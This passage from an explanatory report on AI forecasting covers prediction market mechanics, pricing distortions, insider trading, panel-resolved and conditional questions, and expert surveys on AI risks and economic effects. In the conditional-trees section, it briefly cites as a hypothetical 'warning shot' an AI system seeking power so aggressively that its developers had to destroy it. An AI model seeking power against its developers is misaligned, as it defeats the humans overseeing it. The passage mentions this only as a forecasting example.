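With b = 100 and no shares sold, C is 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 and the price is 50%. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 97.4 and the price rises to 62%. The trader pays the increase in C, about $28, which averages 56 cents per share because each share costs slightly more than the one before. With b = 1,000, the same 50 shares would cost about $25 and move the price only to 51%. A larger b therefore makes prices harder to move, but it also raises the most the sponsor can lose, which is b × ln 2, or $69 in the first case and $693 in the second.

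The name comes from the log score. If the event happens, the trader in the example makes $50 − $28.09 = $21.91, which equals 100 × (ln 0.622 − ln 0.5). The program pays each trader b times the amount by which they improved the market's log score, and charges those who made it worse. A trader with enough money who cares only about expected profit should keep buying until the price equals their own probability. A funder can use the LMSR to commission a forecast with a fixed maximum budget, paying for improvements to the price without having to decide whom to recruit.

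Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) found that LMSR markets, which use an automated market maker, gave more accurate forecasts than order-book markets, especially on questions with little trading. They also found that markets were statistically tied with teams of forecasters who stated probabilities directly. Who took part mattered more than the method, since small groups of elite forecasters beat larger ordinary crowds under both. Manifold also uses an automated market maker, though with a different formula.

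### The AI contracts on offer

AI is a minor subject on the real-money exchanges. In early 2026, sport alone made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Polymarket's other trading included $686,000 on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in one week. *Mantic Monday* attributes the gap between the exchanges' sports shares to regulation, because US regulators tolerated sports betting but disliked contracts on subjects such as war, and Polymarket had operated offshore.

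The contracts on AGI announcements are priced at 64% on Kalshi and 12% on Polymarket, but these prices aren't directly comparable because Kalshi's contract covers every company and allows two more years. Traders have also bet on corporate news, including the launches of OpenAI's Sora video generator, GPT-5 and ChatGPT browser, and whether Sam Altman would return as the company's chief executive in 2023. Polymarket has also run a series on which company's model will top a public leaderboard at the end of the month. These contracts suit traders because they resolve quickly, but they provide little information about the long-term questions funders care about.

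Prices for the same event can also differ between sites, and a small gap can last because trading on it earns little and is risky. At one point in 2025, the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year was 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. A trader could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for 24 cents and "no" on Polymarket for 73 cents, paying 97 cents for a pair that would normally return $1. The profit of about 3%, before fees, was no better than several months of interest, and the trader would have lost the whole 97 cents if Polymarket had counted some remark as an announcement and Kalshi hadn't.

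OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025. A Manifold market on whether AGI would actually arrive that year stood at 14%, so traders may have expected a company to announce AGI before AGI existed.

The most important AI questions have deadlines years away, but serious questions can attract money when the deadline is close. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on risks such as a military strike by Friday or a US bank failure by the end of January. Their combined volume was $3.8 billion, an average of about $1.3 million each.

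### Money tied up for years

Suppose a contract will pay $1 in four years if AI reaches some milestone by then. Everyone agrees that the probability is 40%, and traders can earn 4% a year in a savings account. A dollar paid in four years is worth $1/1.04⁴, or 85.5 cents, today. "Yes" is therefore worth 0.4 × 85.5 = 34 cents, and "no" is worth 0.6 × 85.5 = 51 cents.

Buying "yes" makes sense only below 34 cents, and buying "no" only below 51 cents, which means "yes" has to cost more than 49 cents. If "yes" costs from 34 to 49 cents, a new trader would do better with the savings account. The price could therefore stay at 47 cents even though everyone knows the chance is 40%.

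The range gets wider with time, and for unlikely events nearly all of it lies above the true probability:

| True probability | One year | Four years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38–42 cents | 34–49 cents | 27–59 cents |
| 2% | 2–6 cents | 2–16 cents | 1–34 cents |

A ten-year contract on an AI disaster could trade at 20 cents even if every trader puts the chance at 2%, because a trader betting against it would have to lock up 80 cents for a decade to gain 20.

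People will still trade if they disagree enough. In the four-year example, a "yes" buyer and a "no" buyer can both expect to beat the savings account only if their probabilities are at least 17 percentage points apart (1.04⁴ − 1 = 0.17). A long-dated market therefore tends to attract people with strong opinions. Someone whose careful research supports moving the price from 40% to 45% has no reason to trade.

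Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi does this across its markets, and Polymarket does it for selected long-dated ones. If the interest rate matched the return traders could earn elsewhere, the range would disappear. If the rate were one percentage point below that return, the four-year range would shrink from about 15 cents to 4.

Interest matters less to the most skilled traders, who can earn far more from contracts that resolve soon. FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, initially worth $100,000, grew by 6% between June and early September 2026, Hindustan Times reports. If the company could earn 6% every three months for four years, it would value the "yes" contract at only 16 cents and the "no" contract at 24. One of Preseen's developers did much better, turning $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such traders have little reason to spend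 time and money on contracts about AI milestones in 2030.

Traders also have less reason to research a question that may never get an answer. If there is a 20% chance that the organiser will annul the question and refund everyone, the expected reward for finding a mistake in the price falls by 20%, but the research takes just as much work.

One suggested solution is a chain of one-year markets. Each pays out according to the price of the next, and only the last depends on the event itself. Traders then get their money back every year. But they can't expect to profit from correcting this year's price if next year's is likely to be wrong in the same way, so the chain helps only if they expect the error to shrink a little each year. Another idea is to hold stakes in shares instead of cash, so that traders don't give up investment returns while they wait.

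### Winnings that would be worthless

Paying traders interest can't fix the price of a contract on whether AI will cause human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on "yes". Even someone who thinks extinction is 30% likely has no financial reason to buy "yes" at any price above zero, while "no" pays out in every future where anyone is alive to collect. The price would therefore mostly reflect interest rates and traders' wish to make a statement.

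Less extreme outcomes cause a smaller distortion. Suppose an AI milestone would make people so rich, or the economy so chaotic, that a dollar would be worth only a fraction w of what it is worth otherwise. If the probability is p, and interest is left aside, traders break even at a price of

> pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If the milestone has a 40% chance of happening and traders value a dollar half as much if it does, "yes" trades at 25 cents. A reader who took that price as a probability would underestimate the chance of the milestone by 15 percentage points. The distortion can also go the other way. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might value a dollar more if the milestone happens, and would pay more than 40 cents for "yes" as insurance.

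The danger of a catastrophe has less effect on contracts about other things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will die next week, and a contract that costs $50 will certainly pay $70 the week after if anyone is alive. The contract is worth buying for anyone who doesn't plan to spend the $50 this week, even though the expected payment is only $35, because the $50 would also be useless after a catastrophe.

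An exchange may also cancel a contract, leaving the winners unpaid. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Ali Khamenei would lose power as Iran's supreme leader. After air strikes killed him in February 2026, the company said it didn't allow betting on death, cancelled the wagers and gave refunds, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*. Traders betting on an AI disaster would have to consider whether an exchange would also cancel their contracts if people died.

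### One million forecasts

Despite these problems, prices have matched outcomes well on average. In *The knowability of the future* (*PNAS*, October 2026), Gilead and colleagues analysed about a million resolved questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Metaculus isn't a market, so the results apply to collective forecasts more generally. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, as well as across the platforms and in many of the subjects.

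Forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate later mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen, which moved prices closer to 0% or 100%. The early calibration is encouraging for people who need a forecast well before the deadline, but a one-month contract has only about three weeks left at that point, so the finding is weak evidence about AI questions for 2030.

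The averages also hide errors in the subjects that matter most here. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those involving elections. On security questions, Gilead told Globes, events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Traders were better at predicting war than peace, which Gilead attributes to wishful thinking. About 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, so overall accuracy could look excellent even if forecasts about technology were poor.

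The technology category covers much more than AI, and a bias in the category doesn't necessarily apply to every kind of AI question. For example, traders might overestimate the chance that a company will release a product on time but underestimate how capable the product will be. The time-value problem would leave unlikely events with distant deadlines overpriced, but enthusiasm for new technology could have the same effect.

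Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, calls the overall calibration hard to beat. But DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a less favourable study by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, covering 2,500 markets with $2.5 billion in volume. Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest exchanges, were the least and second-least accurate, while the smaller PredictIt did better. The researchers suggest that traders were following each other. Hypermind, another smaller exchange, reports that its own average calibration error was under one percentage point over 1,141 markets (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*). Such comparisons between sites are rough because the sites ask different questions.

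Calibration can vary within one exchange. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that on Kalshi's political contracts, the relation between prices and outcomes differed between large and small trades. On Polymarket, the same effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for correlation between trades in the same market. An exchange with a good record on interest rates may therefore still be poorly calibrated on AI.

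### Trading on inside knowledge

A small minority of traders seems to produce much of the markets' accuracy. Researchers at London Business School and Yale studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion in transactions from 2023 to 2025. They classed only 3.14% of users as skilled winners, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. That group and the market makers, who earn money by always offering to buy and sell, took more than 30% of all profits. Skilled traders may do better research, but some people win because they already know the outcome.

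Employees of AI companies often know about launches before the public does. OpenAI fired an employee in February 2026 after an internal investigation found they had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy bans staff from using such information for personal gain.

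Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see the trades of each account, or wallet, but not who owns it. The analytics firm Unusual Whales used these records to identify 77 suspicious OpenAI-related positions in 60 wallets. In the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, another new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and then stopped trading.

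Large, well-timed bets from new wallets are suspicious, but they don't prove that an insider was involved. The bettor could have heard a rumour or copied an earlier bet. Unusual Whales also searched for trades that turned out well, and some of those would exist by luck alone. No public information links the 77 positions to the dismissed employee.

*Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading can only make prices more accurate, so it helps people who want information even though it hurts other traders. If the price of "browser launch this week" jumps from 20% to 80%, readers learn something true even if an insider caused the jump. Over time, though, insider trading can drive away people whose knowledge the market needs.

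For example, suppose a market maker thinks a launch is 50% likely, and one in five traders already knows the answer. The others buy "yes" or "no" at random. If the launch is going ahead, 60% of the orders will be for "yes", made up of the 20% who know and half of the other 80%. If it isn't, only 40% will be. An order for "yes" therefore raises the probability of a launch to 60%, and the market maker has to charge at least 60 cents to avoid a loss. For the same reason, it can pay no more than 40 cents to someone selling "yes". An outsider whose research suggests a 55% chance can't expect to make money at either price, and stays away.

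That loss matters most on questions that no insider can answer. An OpenAI employee may know next week's launch date but not whether AI will be doing most AI research by 2029. Prices on the 2029 question depend on outsiders who are willing to do research, and those outsiders may leave if they keep losing money on launch dates.

Insider trading also breaches the employee's duty to the company and can reveal secrets to competitors. It gives staff a reason to delay a launch or leak a result to win a bet. Traders with large bets may also put pressure on the people who report outcomes. After an Iranian missile attack in March 2026, Polymarket traders demanded that a *Times of Israel* reporter change an article that affected their bets, and one threatened the reporter's life. Staff at METR or a benchmark organisation could face similar pressure if enough money depended on their results.

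Exchanges and prosecutors have responded to such cases. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). It searches social media and employment records for links between traders and events, and blocks salaried campaign staff from election markets by matching names against official lists. The same check would be harder for contracts about AI companies' products, because those companies don't publish complete staff lists. Kalshi has also reported suspicious trades to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets at the federal level. An employee of the YouTube creator MrBeast was suspended and fined more than $20,000.

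Kalshi verifies every customer's identity, while users of Polymarket's international site can trade under a pseudonym, though this doesn't always protect them from prosecution. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google employee with fraudulently making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for on Google. The employee did not enter a plea at the first court appearance.

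Congress was threatening stricter rules by then, and the exchanges argued that they could police themselves. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). In October, Kalshi was reviewing a handful of small bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026). Small bets like these are harder to tell apart from lucky guesses, and they could move the price in a thinly traded AI market.

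### Markets inside companies

A company can also invite its employees to trade on what they know. Google opened an internal market in 2005 with questions on topics such as product launches and demand for its services. Employees traded with a play currency and exchanged their winnings for tickets to a raffle for cash and other prizes. More winnings meant more tickets, so the raffle rewarded every good trade, unlike a contest that rewards only first place.

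The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets had few traders and weak incentives, but they beat the companies' expert forecasts, with a mean squared error as much as 25% lower. Prices in Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, and earlier work by Cowgill and colleagues found that new employees contributed to this. Biases in the markets generally shrank as traders gained experience and less skilled ones left.

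Many companies nevertheless closed their internal markets, and poor accuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason. Someone has to keep writing and settling questions, and employees may lose interest once the novelty wears off, especially if managers don't act on the prices. An accurate forecast can also be unwelcome. If a manager has promised a launch by June and the market price implies a 20% chance, the whole company can see that staff doubt the promise.

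AI companies have published little about any internal prediction markets. The main exception is Google, where an employee started a new one in 2020. That employee later became chief technology officer at Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch.

An AI company could use an internal prediction market to forecast whether its next model will cross a dangerous capability threshold, or whether a safety test will be ready before the planned release. Staff could express doubts without confronting a manager. But everyone with access would also see their colleagues' combined knowledge, and anyone who learned an accurate internal price on a launch date could use it to bet profitably on Polymarket.

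## Questions about distant events and about the effects of a choice

An AI company might learn from an accurate internal market that its next model has a 20% chance of crossing a dangerous capability threshold, but it wouldn't learn how much a three-month delay would reduce the danger, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050. Planners often need answers to questions like these most, but ordinary scoring, which compares a forecast with what happened, works badly for both kinds.

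Accuracy prizes give forecasters less incentive when the event is decades away. If money earns 4% a year, a $1,000 prize paid in 2050 is worth about $390 today, and one paid in 2100 is worth about $55. Buyers also can't wait decades to find out which forecasters to trust. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one encouraging study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and its forecasters were people, not AI systems.

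A forecast about the effects of a choice can be only partly checked, because only the chosen option has an outcome. If a company delays releasing a model and nothing goes wrong, nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay.

### Panel-resolved questions

A panel-resolved question asks forecasters to predict what a named group of people will later say. Organisers use the format for milestones that no single test captures, such as the automation of AI research. They can also use it to score forecasts about distant events sooner. For a question about 2100, an organiser can score forecasters this month by comparing their answers with those of a separate group of skilled forecasters.

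Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they think the panel will say. If they expect the panel to be honest and well informed, the best way to predict its verdict is usually to work out the truth themselves.

That reason no longer holds when a forecaster thinks the panel will be wrong. Someone who is sure that AI will be doing most AI research by 2029, but expects the panel to be slow to admit it, has an incentive to forecast "no". Immediate scoring has a similar weakness. A forecaster with evidence that the comparison group lacks will lose points by using it. If everyone repeats the conventional view, they all score well, and a buyer could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

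### How LEAP's scenario forecasts were misreported

The first survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in summer 2025, included a question that the panel itself would resolve. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it could outdo any freelance programmer and write prize-worthy books. Members then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

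When the institute published the results in November 2025, it presented these figures as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected that the question had asked for a share of votes. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a panel member believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the member expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The expected share is

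> 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the member's best answer was the expected value, 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

Probably few members worked this out. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The answers are therefore probably a mix of vote shares and personal probabilities, and rewording the report can't separate them.

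By early December, the institute had reworded the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to make clear that each scenario was only the best match of three. Members could not answer "none of these", so someone who expected far less progress than the slow scenario described still had to count that outcome as slow. The slow scenario was fairly demanding, although some respondents thought it had already happened. It included household robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032.

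The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no answer to score forecasts against. They also said that they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's, and noted that the error affected one question out of 18 and did not change the main findings. That last point is fair, but the affected question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

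The format also makes it unclear what members believe. A member who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will split evenly whatever happens. One critic suggested asking members for their own probabilities, unscored, and then for a scored forecast of the panel's verdict. Surveys would take longer, but buyers would get the probabilities they wanted and could still check members' accuracy.

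### LEAP's question about AGI

In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year this would happen, if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
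- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this a strict definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read these results as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the experts' dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back in:

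| Year | Chance of agreement by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, that happens in about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

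This is only an approximation, because the expert with the median probability may not be the expert with the median year. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens | Overall chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2080 | Shortly after 2080 |
| B | 80% | 2035 | A few years after 2035 |
| C | 40% | 2050 | Not before 2100 |

The medians are again 80% and 2050, but the middle halfway date is now after 2080. To get an exact answer, the organiser would have to work out each expert's own halfway date and take the median. LEAP's error is probably much smaller than the one in this example, since people who think AGI is likely tend to expect it sooner.

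The forecasts may also depend on whether members expect the panel to last. LEAP's organisers have planned for at least three years of surveys, so there may be no panel to ask in 2057. Members who suspect this have little reason to think about how a future panel would vote, and may instead report when they expect AGI.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. An example is "If the United States introduces licences for advanced AI in 2027, will there be a serious AI accident in 2028?" The organiser annuls the question if the condition isn't met. If a planner also gets a forecast that assumes there is no licensing law, it is usually a mistake to treat the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the law.

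Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems are becoming dangerous. The government will see any warning signs before forecasters do, and would pass a law with 80% probability if the systems are dangerous and 10% if they aren't. Either way, the law would cut the chance of an accident by a quarter.

| | Chance of an accident if AI is dangerous | Chance if it isn't | Correct conditional forecast | Chance if the law were imposed or ruled out at random |
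|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30% | 3% | 24% | 11% |
| No law | 40% | 4% | 7% | 15% |

The law passes in 31% of cases, made up of 24% in which AI is dangerous and 7% in which it isn't. News that the law has passed therefore raises the probability of danger from 30% to 77%, and the accident forecast rises with it. Both conditional forecasts are correct and would score well on average. Licensing lowers the accident risk from 15% to 11%, but a planner who took the difference between the two forecasts as the law's effect would conclude that licensing more than triples the risk.

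Statisticians call this confounding, and it occurs when something influences both the choice and the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an opposition party that wins an election because the economy is bad. The economy may well stay bad the next year, whatever the party does. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a similar case, in which traders' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States depend on who wins the presidency, but only because who leads North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack.

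One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each state of the world. In the licensing example, the columns for dangerous and harmless AI both show that the law helps. But ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would answer that many questions, but an AI forecaster could. At least one company already does something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, though nobody has studied how well it works. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025.

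The institute's researchers are now testing forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. These tests may show whether AI forecasters can tell a cause from a warning sign, but not how much they know about AI policy.

### Markets that refund bets

Traders can bet on conditional questions too, and everyone gets their money back if the condition isn't met. If the condition has probability c, and the outcome has probability p once the condition is met, a trader who pays x for the usual $1 contract expects a profit of

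> c × (p − x)

The trader breaks even at x = p, so the price can serve as a conditional probability even if the condition is unlikely. But as with any question that may be annulled, traders have less reason to correct the price when a refund is likely.

Robin Hanson, who devised the LMSR, has proposed using such markets to make decisions, a system called futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, wondering whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders bet on Tesla's share price six months from now in two markets. The first refunds all bets unless Musk is fired, and the second refunds them unless he stays. If the price is higher in the first market, firing Musk looks like a good idea.

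The market has the same weakness as the licensing forecast. If Denholm fired Musk out of personal hatred, traders might expect her to damage Tesla in other ways, and would bet on a lower share price even if they thought a new chief executive would do better. Hanson himself warned in 2013 that prices could be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders don't.

Promising to do whatever the markets favour can fail to solve the board's problem, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Traders know that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that the side is heads. Traders bet for a week on whether each coin will land heads. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

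Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may sensibly pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. Dynomight also proves that changing the payout formula can't make traders always bid what they believe. Traders' beliefs about what would happen in a cancelled market don't affect what they earn, so the price can't reveal those beliefs.

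A reader of Dynomight's essay replied that the refund protects traders only while the option they bet on is unlikely to be chosen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that amputating a leg is the best treatment for a patient's cancer. Traders can safely bid up "amputate", because the market will probably refund their bets. But if the price rises so far that the surgeon might amputate, anyone who doubts the treatment has a reason to sell. On this argument, the market can badly misprice options that will probably be rejected and still rank the best option first.

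Hanson replied to the essay in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, and in comments, arguing mainly that decision-makers should want whichever conditional estimate wins bets. This argument seems reasonable for a board that knows no more than the traders and always follows the market, but it doesn't work for the government in the licensing example, where the estimates that win bets are 24% and 7%.

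Making the decision at random would remove the confounding. A company could announce that a lottery will settle one in twenty of its minor decisions, and refund all bets on the others. The price would then reflect the effect of the choice, because only chance would have determined the choice. But 95% of the trades would be cancelled, and no government is likely to decide on AI licensing by lottery.

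### Conditional trees

Conditional questions can also make distant events easier to track by identifying earlier events that should change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction and then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would raise that probability a lot. The interviewer then asked them to suppose the earlier events had happened and to name further ones at later dates, which produced a branching diagram called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it happened and if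 it didn't.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score on the final question. If a forecaster's probability of extinction moves from p to q, the expected gain is

> q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A question's value is this gain averaged over its "yes" and "no" answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. Dividing that value by the value of knowing the final answer gives a percentage.

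For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and considers two possible warning signs:

| Warning sign | Chance it appears | Chance of disaster if it appears | Chance if it doesn't | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% of the maximum |
| Dramatic | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 2% of the maximum |

A dramatic sign would change the forecast more, but it will probably never appear, and forecasters learn almost nothing from its absence. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic signs.

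Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, meaning it would remove only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%. The comparison favors the new method because users of those platforms weren't trying to write questions about extinction. It also relies on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

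A planner can use a tree to decide what to watch for, but not what to do. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if there was a "warning shot", such as an AI system seeking power so aggressively that its developers had to destroy it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that a warning shot might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Both can be true, because a warning shot can be evidence that AI is dangerous even if the response to it makes people safer.

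### AI and the risk of an epidemic

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. The experts then reconsidered the risk under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

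Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers then arranged a comparison with human virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. A buyer who noted only the 0.3% would have relied on an assumption that was already false. The conditional forecast was more useful because it gave the experts' estimate for the case in which the condition was met.

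The study also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts evidently thought such measures would work, though some of the drop may be because they expected governments and companies in that scenario to take the danger seriously in other ways too.

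Checking these numbers against events would take far too long. Even if the yearly risk were 1.5%, it would take about 46 years for an epidemic to become more likely than not.

A follow-up project linked the forecasts to a result that researchers could measure sooner. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference between the groups was a fair estimate of the models' effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results and to say how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

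| | Median forecast of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference in actual success was not statistically significant. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The group said the median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The trial directly measured AI's effect on novices' laboratory skills, but estimating the chance of an outbreak from those skills still requires judgement.

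### The economic effects of AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional questions to find out why people disagree about AI and the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It reused the scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and an expert panel would again choose the one that best matched what had happened. This time respondents gave each scenario a probability, and the average economist gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid.

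Respondents forecast each economic measure overall and then for each scenario. The economists' medians for 2050 were:

| Measure | Latest figure | Overall forecast | Forecast if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

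People who work on AI expected growth of 5.3% in the rapid scenario. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers have considered possible.

The conditional answers suggest that economists' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They also disagreed about how capable AI will become, and the middle half of their estimates of the probability of slow progress ran from 17% to 60%. But when Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the forecasts between these two causes, capabilities explained less of it. An earlier analysis came to the opposite conclusion. If the new result is right, better forecasts of benchmark scores would do little to settle the economists' disagreement.

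Answering such questions consistently is hard. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects 3.5% growth in that case, an overall average of 2.5% implies about 2.3% in the other scenarios. The researchers asked people to reconsider contradictory answers, but 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, still could not be reconciled. In these cases, the overall forecast was too narrow for the probability the economist had given to rapid progress.

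The study's best-known figure, about ten million American jobs lost to AI by 2050, comes from comparing scenarios. The economists' median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force was 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. The researchers applied that difference of 4.2 percentage points to about 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million people, and rounded down. They warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

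For six policies, respondents had to estimate the effect of the policy alone, ignoring the political conditions that might lead to its adoption. The median economist expected a programme to retrain displaced workers to raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point by 2030, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two points. This wording avoids the problem in the licensing example, but later statistics could not settle the answers, because they will never show the same economy with and without the policy. The study's prizes therefore went to the respondents who gave the best reasons.

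## How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for decades, but organisers have scored several sets of AI forecasts that looked six months to three years ahead. Forecasts of test scores were too low more often than too high, and the biggest recent misses were on revenue and mathematics. Forecasts of computing power, research papers and public concern were too high.

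### Contests from before ChatGPT

Few of the people who made forecasts between 2019 and 2022 had seen a language model do much useful work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In Jacob Steinhardt's contest, forecasters had until the end of September 2021 to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision tests. Adversarial CIFAR-10 required models to classify small images altered to fool them, and Something Something v2 required them to recognise simple actions in short videos.

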